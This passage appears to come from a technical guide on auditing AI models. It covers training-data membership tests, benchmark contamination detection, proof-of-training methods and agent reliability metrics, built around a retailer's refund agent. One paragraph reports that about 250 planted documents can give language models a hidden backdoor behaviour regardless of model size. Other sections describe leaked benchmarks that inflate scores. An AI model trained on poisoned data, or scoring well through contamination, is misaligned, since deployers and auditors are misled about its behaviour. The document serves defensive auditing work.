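Zhang and colleagues prove that this error rate holds without the need to retrain the model, which was the obstacle with ordinary documents. The proof requires that the owner draw the marker at random and that publishing it not affect other training documents. A meaningless code that only a web crawler is likely to read meets the second condition, unlike "Harry Potter", whose publication influenced other documents. Rossi and colleagues' test of random strings that already appear in documents uses the same principle, but an owner who plants a marker can choose its length and how many copies to plant.

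Both choices matter, because the model has to retain the marker. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on hashes, which are random-looking strings that programmers use to identify files. At a 5% false positive rate, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the training data. Longer hashes needed fewer copies. One hash of 128 characters occurred only 12 times but scored about ten standard deviations away from the average random alternative, while hashes of 32 characters gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. Copies spread over many documents helped more than copies within one. In smaller models they trained themselves, markers became harder to detect as the training data grew, but easier as the model grew.

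A marker can also be ordinary-looking text. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted invented passages into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights from scratch. Existing methods could not detect that the model had trained on the books. Long traps repeated many times made detection possible, with an AUC of 0.75, which is useful but far from proof in a single case. Wei and colleagues object that such traps allow an exact test only if the owner draws them at random. Many developers also delete duplicate text before training, which can remove repeated traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting near-copies instead, because software that looks only for exact duplicates would not remove them.

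*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a marker for fine-tuning data that an auditor can detect from a model's replies alone, without the token probabilities needed to rank codes. The owner uses a secret key to rewrite a dataset so that it slightly favours certain words. A model fine-tuned on that dataset picks up some of the preference, mainly at points where several next words are about equally plausible. The auditor collects replies similar to the dataset and uses the key to score the words at those points. The expected average score is 1/2 if the model did not train on the dataset. A standard test converts any excess over 1/2 into a p-value.

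None of this helps with the old conversations in claim A unless they already contain random codes, because a marker added today appears only in copies made from now on. The retailer also cannot treat an unusual phrase from an old conversation as a marker, because it did not draw the phrase at random.

The retailer can still mark any conversations it shares in future with a unique code. If each recipient gets a different code, a match would also show whose copy ended up in the training data. The retailer should deposit the codes with a third party beforehand. Otherwise, the supplier could object that the retailer chose a code after seeing which ones the model was most likely to produce.

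If a planted code comes first, the auditor can write: "The model ranked this code first of 10,000. If it had not been trained on text containing the code, the chance of this would have been 1 in 10,000." If the code ranks in the middle, the auditor can write that the test found no trace of it, and should state the number of marked documents. The supplier may still have trained on the conversations, but used too few marked documents to leave a trace or deleted the codes first. Wei and colleagues also leave open whether a marker learned in pre-training survives later fine-tuning.

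### Leaked test questions

Contamination inflates a benchmark score because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Let s be the model's success rate on unfamiliar questions, r its success rate on leaked ones and c the share of questions that leaked. The score is then

(1 − c)s + cr.

Suppose the refund agent solves 80% of unfamiliar questions, but 40% of the benchmark leaked and it gets 98% of the leaked questions right. It will score 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 98%, or 87.2%. A buyer who relies on that score would expect about 13 mistakes in every 100 new requests and get about 20. The inflation may be worse in large models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a machine translation study by Kocyigit and colleagues, who found that larger models were more sensitive to contamination.

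Test questions can leak without anyone meaning to cheat. People copy them onto websites that developers later crawl. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark that is clean today may therefore be contaminated after the next crawl. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that testing can also cause leaks, because a developer may store the questions that evaluators send to a model through its service and train a later model on them. The refund agent's supplier could have leaked the benchmark this way just by running it on the underlying model.

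Some benchmark creators put a marker in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base could both reproduce the marker from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. This is only a warning sign, because the marker is public and also appears in discussions of the benchmark. But GPT-4-base also perfectly recalled large portions of the code for 4 of 19 benchmark tasks, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a well-known puzzle set. That is a good reason to distrust its scores on those four. People had already raised similar doubts about GPT-4's score on programming problems from the website Codeforces, which OpenAI had initially described as free of contamination.

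In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a more formal test based on the order of a benchmark's questions. Many benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model that did may have learned which question follows which. The auditor calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the published order is the most probable of the 100, the p-value is 0.01.

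In an experiment with a model of 1.4 billion weights, this worked for test sets of as few as 1,000 questions, sometimes even when they appeared only twice in the training data. The researchers found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public language models. However, the test needs token probabilities and misses questions that leaked one at a time or in a different order. It can also falsely indicate contamination if the benchmark's creators sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, since a model may assign a higher probability to a sensible order than to a random one.

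*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the model's text output, not its token probabilities. At selected points in a document, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed before that text. The excerpts often help the model predict the right token if the document is new to it. If the model has memorised the document, its prediction is often right without the excerpts, and adding them is more likely to make it wrong.

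The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse. In one document from the training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, which gives a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a newer document, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, which gives 1/11, or 0.09. Predictions change at only about a tenth of all points, so the researchers save queries by choosing 16 points per document where its wording overlaps with the excerpts. An audit of 100 documents then takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 queries.

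On 11 open models with known training data, the test separated datasets used in training from unused ones with an average AUC of 0.952, compared with averages of 0.56 to 0.73 for three other text-only methods. But the unused datasets were all newer than the models, so differences in date or topic may account for some of this result. The researchers argue that such differences would not easily explain why extra excerpts make predictions worse.

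The test was much less useful on five commercial models, where it neither confirmed nor ruled out contamination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied conversationally instead of continuing the document, and gave the expected token at only about 1% of the points. Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did continue the text, but datasets that they had probably trained on scored close to new ones from 2026. MMLU, a widely copied benchmark, scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. It may still be contaminated, because a strong model predicts so much of it correctly without help that few predictions can improve. The test also requires a service that lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn this feature. Zarzecki and colleagues tried other methods and likewise concluded that current detectors cannot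 certify a benchmark as clean.

For the refund agent's benchmark in claim A, the auditor can start with dates. Questions written after all training had ended cannot have leaked into it. But the auditor needs the supplier's actual training dates because, as Zhang and colleagues note, some developers use data from after a model's official cutoff.

If the dates make a leak possible, the auditor can write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. Suppose the agent gets 92% of the 500 published questions right, but only 81% of 200 new ones. The difference of 11 percentage points is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new questions might be harder, which the auditor can check by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before the benchmark existed. If that model does equally well on both, difficulty probably does not explain the agent's drop.

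The auditor can also check whether the agent completes long published questions word for word. The order test would require token probabilities from the supplier. Lau and colleagues' test would probably fail because the agent, like the two Claude models, is built to reply to customers, not to continue documents.

If the agent reproduces long questions from the benchmark, the auditor can write that the benchmark's text was in the training data and that claim A is false. A lower score on new questions justifies a weaker statement: "The agent scored 11 points lower on new questions of similar difficulty, which is consistent with contamination." Even without proof of a leak, the retailer would have good reason to expect performance closer to 81% than 92%.

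If the tests find nothing, the auditor can report no sign of contamination, but not that the benchmark was clean. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording which material the auditor tested for, what access the test assumed, how the auditor calibrated it and checked for false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. With those details, a reader can judge whether the tests could have found a leak.

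## Checking training data with the developer's cooperation

If the supplier gives the auditor on-site access to the training files, logs and weights, the auditor can look for the retailer's conversations directly instead of inferring their presence from the agent's output. But there may be too much text to read, and the auditor must also check whether the supplier really used these files.

### Searching and sampling the files

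The best-known inspection of a training dataset needed no permission because the dataset was public. LAION-5B was a list of 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for images of child sexual abuse.

According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly compared hashes of the image files with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images, without viewing any abuse content. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes, while a perceptual hash stays roughly the same if somebody resizes the picture. The researchers also found new candidates by using classifiers and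 looking for images similar to the matches, and outside organisations then verified these candidates. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outsiders had validated.

LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) compared its links with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and with a further list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It calls this number an upper bound, but that covers only material that somebody had already identified. The two organisations' hashes matched at most 1,147 of the removed links. At least 1,089 matched only Thiel's list, so an auditor without that list would have missed about half of the links removed.

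For claim A, the auditor already has a list of what to look for. Hashes of the old conversations will match only exact copies, so the auditor should also search for any randomly generated return codes, which may survive when somebody changes the names or trims the text.

An auditor can draw a random sample to learn what else a dataset contains. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, did this with CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions. They downloaded 12.8 million random entries, so each item they found stood for about 1,000 in the collection. They estimated that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images of résumés and at least 100 million faces that its automatic blurring tool had missed. They used software to flag possible personal details, but it mislabelled random digits as identity numbers and bank accounts, so they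 checked the flagged items by hand. They also found that 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so an auditor who samples a list of links may miss items that a developer downloaded two years earlier.

An auditor who checks about 3,000 random documents has a 95% chance of finding at least one from a category that makes up 0.1% of the data, since the chance of missing them all is (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The size of the dataset hardly affects this. If the auditor finds none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the category makes up less than about 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be almost a million.

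Sampling is a poor way to find something rare. Suppose that 250 of a billion documents are harmful. A random million will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

To raise this to 95%, the auditor would need to read about 12 million documents, which would take one person 23 years at a minute each, without breaks. These figures also assume that the reader recognises every harmful document. If software reads the documents instead and misses half of the harmful ones, the 22% falls to 12%.

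*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden behaviour whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. A hundred documents were not enough. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which a sample of 3,000 documents would probably reveal.

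The auditor is more likely to find dialogues from a small source by sampling each source separately. Suppose the supplier has 100,000 sample dialogues, of which 2,000 came from a contractor, and 20 of those are the retailer's. A random sample of 300 from the whole collection has a 6% chance of including any of the 20, compared with 96% for a random sample of 300 from the contractor's file. The auditor therefore has good reason to ask where each file came from before sampling.

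### Proof of training data

Even a perfect search of the developer's files can mislead an auditor if the developer trained on different files. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a set of checks, called proof of training data, to address this. The developer commits to the data before training and keeps a record during training. The auditor later tests the record and re-runs parts of the training.

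To commit to the data, the developer computes a hash H of every document, joins these hashes and a random number r into one long string, and hashes the string:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r ),

where ∘ means "followed by". The result, s, determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer changes one letter of one document, both change completely.

This prevents two ways of faking a record for a finished model. The developer could choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished ones, or could invent or rearrange documents so that each update pushes the weights in the desired direction. Both methods require a free choice of starting weights or document order, which s removes.

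During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and afterwards gives them to the auditor along with the data and code. The auditor can then use the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and less well later. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unused documents − loss on d,

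where the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. In a genuine record, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. There is no such jump if the developer made up the checkpoints, for instance by averaging two real ones. If the developer joined the records of two different training runs, the later checkpoints show no trace of the documents from before the join. The test can also reveal that the developer skipped documents it claims to have used, even when it skipped only 5% of those between two checkpoints.

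However, the test cannot reveal extra documents, because the auditor doesn't know which ones to test. For that, the auditor has to start from one checkpoint, Wᵢ₋₁, train on the declared documents alone and compare the result, Ŵ, with the developer's next checkpoint, Wᵢ. The difference between them is

‖Ŵ − Wᵢ‖ / ½( ‖Ŵ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ),

which is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved. It is rarely zero even for an honest developer, because different computers round numbers differently. The auditor therefore has to accept anything below some tolerance.

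Choi and colleagues tried this on a model with 124 million weights, whose training they divided into 18 segments. They added undeclared text to one segment, 5% more from a different source or 50% more from the same source. The test based on M showed nothing unusual, but the weights moved noticeably further in that segment, and re-running it did not reproduce the reported result.

When run on 1% of the documents, the tests that don't involve re-running training take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Re-running takes additional computation, so it is practical for only a few segments. If the developer tampered with one of 18 segments and the auditor re-runs three at random, the chance of including the altered segment is 1 in 6. An unusually large change in the weights may help the auditor find that segment, but a developer can hide the change by leaving out as much declared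 text as the undeclared text it adds.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted behaviours. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards some of the model's own outputs, because nobody can commit in advance to text the model hasn't generated yet.

### Replaying a run exactly

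When an auditor repeats a training run to check which data was used, the comparison has to allow for small differences caused by rounding, so small additions to the data can go undetected. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. Two runs of the same training can therefore end with different weights even when the developer has reported the data honestly.

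In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this source of doubt for one model. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that performs additions in the same order and generates the same random numbers on every supported machine. They also fixed the order of the documents, regardless of how many chips share the work, and the order in which the chips combine their results. The software recorded a hash of the model's state at every training step. An auditor can replay a step on a single ordinary computer, doing in sequence the calculations that the original chips did in parallel, and check that the hashes match exactly, without having to allow for small numerical differences.

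Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. This took 80,957 steps on 48 Nvidia H100 chips over 29.5 days. Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

Donaghy and colleagues report that the exact software takes about five times as long to run as ordinary optimised software, not counting the hashes. In the actual run, which included the hashes, it processed about 169,000 tokens a second, compared with 1.14 million for the ordinary version on the same number of chips, so it was nearly seven times slower. Partly for this reason, Open-1B trained on a tenth as many tokens as the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B. It averaged 50.1 on ten benchmark tasks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2.

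One H100 would need roughly three years to replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If volunteers replay 90% of the steps, a developer who tampered with a single step has a 10% chance of escaping detection. The method also requires publishing everything, which a commercial developer would probably object to even more than to the slower training.

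### Tests that use a model's gradients

Sometimes an auditor can get the weights but not the training records. The refund agent's supplier, for instance, may have a copy of the underlying model without knowing what its maker trained it on. The auditor can then try a form of membership inference that uses gradients. The gradient for a document is a list of numbers, one per weight, each measuring how the model's loss on that document would change if that weight changed slightly. Training adjusts the weights using these gradients.

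*Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes GradAudit, a test of this kind for models that handle both images and text. It relies on the observation that, by the end of training, the gradients for examples used in training tend to be stable and similar to one another, while those for other examples are noisier. The auditor needs some examples known to be in the training data and some known not to be. The software divides the gradients into slices and uses these examples to discard the slices that don't help tell the two groups apart. It then measures how closely the remaining slices for a suspected example resemble those for the known training examples.

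The researchers tested it on seven combinations of model and data, each with 1,000 used and 1,000 unused examples:

| Model | Stage tested | AUC of GradAudit | AUC of the best other method | Used examples caught, with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Pre-training | 0.67 | 0.61 | 23.8% |
| PubmedCLIP | Pre-training | 0.81 | 0.62 | 26.3% |
| BLIP-ITM | Pre-training | 0.87 | 0.59 | 49.2% |
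| LLaVA-Med | Pre-training | 0.66 | 0.64 | 13.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Pre-training | 0.64 | 0.51 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, medical images | Fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.78 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fashion images | Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.91 | 66.8% |

GradAudit had the highest AUC in every case, but its advantage was sometimes very small. On the fashion images, measuring the model's loss, which doesn't require the weights, gave an AUC of 0.91. For BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med, the training examples and the unused examples came from different datasets, so part of the result may reflect differences between the datasets. A test with a good AUC can still miss most of the training data. For PubmedCLIP, the test missed about three quarters of the training examples.

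GradAudit can also show whether a model learned a particular image and caption together. Zhu and colleagues shuffled the captions of images that BLIP-ITM had trained on, so that every image and caption came from the training data but the pairs were new. The test distinguished the real pairs from the shuffled ones with an AUC of 0.855. This could matter to a hospital whose scans and reports are sensitive mainly when combined.

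Zhu and colleagues then applied GradAudit to 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films. They estimated that three models had trained on about three times as many of these frames as other methods suggested. This estimate is much less certain, because nobody outside the companies knows the true number. The researchers had no frames known to be unused, so they made comparison examples by pairing frames with the wrong captions. A capable model may respond differently to a correct caption even if it never trained on the frame, which could inflate the estimate.

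### Showing that nothing else was used

To confirm claim A, the auditor has to account for everything that changed the weights. Finding no matching conversation in the supplier's files is not enough. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains a model on privately scraped data and then on an approved dataset. An accurate record of the second stage would not mention the scraped data.

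Asking the developer to search for particular documents doesn't solve this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that outsiders can verify the results of such searches only if they have the actual training data. The developer could run the search honestly on an incomplete set of files.

A simple check is to compare the amount of data the supplier declared with the amount of training it logged. Suppose the log shows 3,000 updates with 32 dialogues each, or 96,000 dialogues. The supplier says it went through a file of 30,000 dialogues three times, which accounts for 90,000. The auditor should ask about the other 6,000, which may have an innocent explanation, such as a run that crashed and restarted. Even if the numbers agree, the supplier could have replaced some of the declared dialogues with others.

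*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system designed to detect both undeclared data and declared data that the developer left out of training. While the model trains, a separate program records compact fingerprints of the weights before and after every update and of the documents used in it. The program signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can alter an entry later without breaking the chain. It also immediately re-runs a random 1% of the updates. This has a 1% chance of catching undeclared documents that affected only one update, and a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) if they affected 300.

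Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With it, training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system reliably detected added documents, which Choi and colleagues' statistical test did not. But the signing program runs on computers the developer controls. The researchers disguise its code to make tampering harder, and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or change its code without invalidating the record. An auditor who suspects deliberate fraud may not want to rely on that assumption, since the developer has plenty of time to study the program.

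The auditor may be able to check the refund agent more thoroughly by re-running all of its fine-tuning, since training on a few tens of thousands of dialogues is a small job compared with pre-training. Donaghy and colleagues explain that common training software has a "deterministic" mode that gives identical results each time on the same machine. If the supplier used this mode and kept the machine, the starting weights, the settings and the files, the second run should produce exactly the same agent. That would be strong evidence that the declared dialogues, and nothing else, turned the underlying model into the agent. If the supplier used the ordinary mode, the auditor can look only for a close match and could miss a few undeclared conversations.

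Even then, the auditor would have confirmed claim A only for the fine-tuning data, unless the maker of the underlying model also cooperates.

### Inspecting data without exposing trade secrets

Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the auditor with its data, weights and code, and they leave confidentiality to later research. Encrypting the training record does not solve this problem by itself because, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes, the person checking it has to decrypt the weights first. The simplest solution is for the auditor to work on a computer that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The auditor brings the search program, the developer reads it before it runs, and the auditor takes away only the agreed results.

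Hashes can limit what either side reveals. LAION could remove links to suspected abuse images without opening them because it had already computed hashes of the images in its dataset. The retailer could also protect its customers by giving the supplier hashes of its conversations instead of the text. But someone would still need both sets of text in one place to search for edited copies.

A developer can also use hashes to let an auditor draw a fair sample without handing over the whole dataset. The developer hashes every document, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it gives to the auditor. The auditor then picks documents at random by number, and the developer shows only those, each with the few hashes that connect it to the final one (about 20 per document for a dataset of a million). The developer can't replace an embarrassing document after the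 auditor has picked it, because the hashes would no longer match. However, matching hashes prove only that the document belongs to the set the developer committed to, and the developer may have trained on other documents.

A zero-knowledge proof, a more ambitious cryptographic tool, lets someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the results of calculations on the data and weights. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which introduced the system, proving the training of a small image classifier cost $2,417. The 2024 paper also notes that an auditor must separately establish that the input data is valid. A developer could correctly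 prove that it had trained on a file even if the file was not what the developer claimed.

Such proofs of training are still far too slow for large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier. At that rate, a proof for Open-1B's 80,957 steps would take more than two years, even if a language model's steps were no harder to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning, a smaller task, and recommends combining them with ordinary records of where data came from. The records would establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proofs would establish which examples it did use.

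In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer proves how well the finished model predicts texts chosen by the auditor, rather than proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't adjust the weights to suit them. The auditor never sees the weights. For a 512-token text, proving the main calculations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

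The proof could help with the tests from outside, which need reliable measurements of how well a model predicts each conversation, but it does not reveal which data the developer used. At a minute per conversation, the supplier could produce proofs for 1,000 suspected conversations and 1,000 comparison ones in about a day and a half. The retailer would then have scores that the supplier could not have made up, but would still have to judge whether those scores were evidence of training.

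## Measuring reliability with repeated and varied tests

To test claim B, that the agent handles 90% of requests correctly, an auditor has to give the agent requests and check what it does. The retailer could not verify the claim even from a complete account of the training data. Most benchmarks run each task once and report the share of successes, but two agents with the same share can behave very differently.

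### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose a steady agent always gets the same 80% of requests right and the other 20% wrong, while an erratic agent can handle any request but fails at random one time in five. If an auditor runs each request once, both agents will score about 80%.

Repeating the requests separates them. Let p be the share of runs in which an agent handles a particular request correctly. The agent's outcome consistency is the average, over all requests, of

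(2p − 1)².

This score is 1 for a request that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

The auditor can also calculate the chance of k successes in a row on a request, averaged over all requests, which researchers write as pass^k. With k = 5, pass^k is 80% for the steady agent and 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the erratic one. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. With five attempts, it is 99.97% for the erratic agent and still 80% for the steady one. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise the erratic agent with a score of almost 100%, 80% or 33%, so the auditor should ask which measure an advertised figure uses.

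The steady agent is much easier for the retailer to manage. Staff can find out which requests it gets wrong, such as orders paid partly by gift card, and handle those themselves. With the erratic agent, any request might fail, and two customers with the same complaint might get different answers.

An auditor who runs each request only a few times will overestimate consistency. In five runs, the erratic agent gets about a third of the requests right every time by luck, and each of those counts as perfectly consistent. Its measured score would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. For K runs, the excess is 4p(1 − p)/K. Auditors should compare agents' scores only when they are based on the same number of runs. They should also check the date of published scores, because Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every request with mixed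 results.

### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI agents. The paper reviews how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability, and identifies four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm.

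| Dimension | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average of (edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's ÷ length of the longer list) |
| | Resources | exp(−average of σ/μ), where μ is the mean cost or time over several runs and σ its standard deviation |
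| Robustness | Faults, changed data formats, reworded requests (three measures) | accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
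| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations, on a scale where the worst count as 1 |

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Suppose it states 80% confidence in every refund decision and gets 80% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which refunds to check. An agent with good discrimination gives its wrong decisions lower confidence than its right ones, so staff can review the least confident tenth and catch many of the mistakes. The Brier score, subtracted from 1 here so that higher is better, reflects both properties. The agent that always states 80% gets 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²), or 0.84, while an agent that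 states 100% for every right decision and 0% for every wrong one gets 1.

A robustness score compares an agent only with itself. An agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks both with and without faults scores a perfect 1, so the auditor has to report the success rate alongside the robustness score.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of it because an average hides rare disasters. They calculate safety separately as

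1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

If the refund agent broke a rule in 2% of cases with an average severity of 0.5, it would score 0.99. An agent with this high a score might still have sent one customer's address to another, so an auditor should list the serious violations individually.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service with a language model playing the customer. An agent succeeds on a τ-bench task if it leaves the database in the correct final state, for instance with the right flight cancelled and the right amount refunded.

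The researchers ran every task five times under identical settings. They then ran it with five rewordings, which GPT-4o wrote to resemble real users' messages, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or caused faults such as timeouts in 20% of the agent's tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

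Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, perhaps because an agent can fail in more ways on the open web than in a simulated airline.

**Consistency.** Agents that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others. They tended to use the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

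**Robustness.** Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed, but the fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before any error reaches the agent. If the real software works the same way, an error reached the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. Rewording lowered scores more, by amounts that varied widely between models.

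**Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was almost useless for identifying individual failures.

**Safety.** Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds, which could cost the retailer money.

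Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show uneven progress between two OpenAI models released about four months apart.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
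| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

The success rate rose by 19 percentage points, but outcome consistency hardly changed. With 26 tasks run five times each, one failure on a task the agent otherwise always solves lowers outcome consistency by about 0.025. The difference of 0.034 between the models could therefore come from one or two runs.

Results from one kind of task may not apply to another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The retailer should prefer a test on its own refund requests to either benchmark.

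### Would a good enough agent make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only at 100%. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence. Agents are still far from that accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do.

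The reply is convincing, but the measures are less independent of accuracy than the researchers say. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so the objection becomes stronger as agents improve.

The Brier score has a similar problem. An agent that always states its own average success rate, a, as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a). At GPT-5.5's success rate on τ-bench, this strategy would score 0.837, only slightly below GPT-5.5's actual 0.844. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, although it would have scored 0.761 by stating 60.3% every time. GPT-5.5's confidence is clearly more useful than GPT-5.2's, but part of its higher score comes from being right more often. An auditor can avoid confusing accuracy with useful confidence by also reporting what this trivial strategy would score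 at the same accuracy.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out measures that don't suit the use. For refunds, the retailer needs the same decision and amount every time, but may not care whether the agent looks up the order or the policy first.

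### Easy questions, asked again

Newer models still lose much of their advantage when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

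Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

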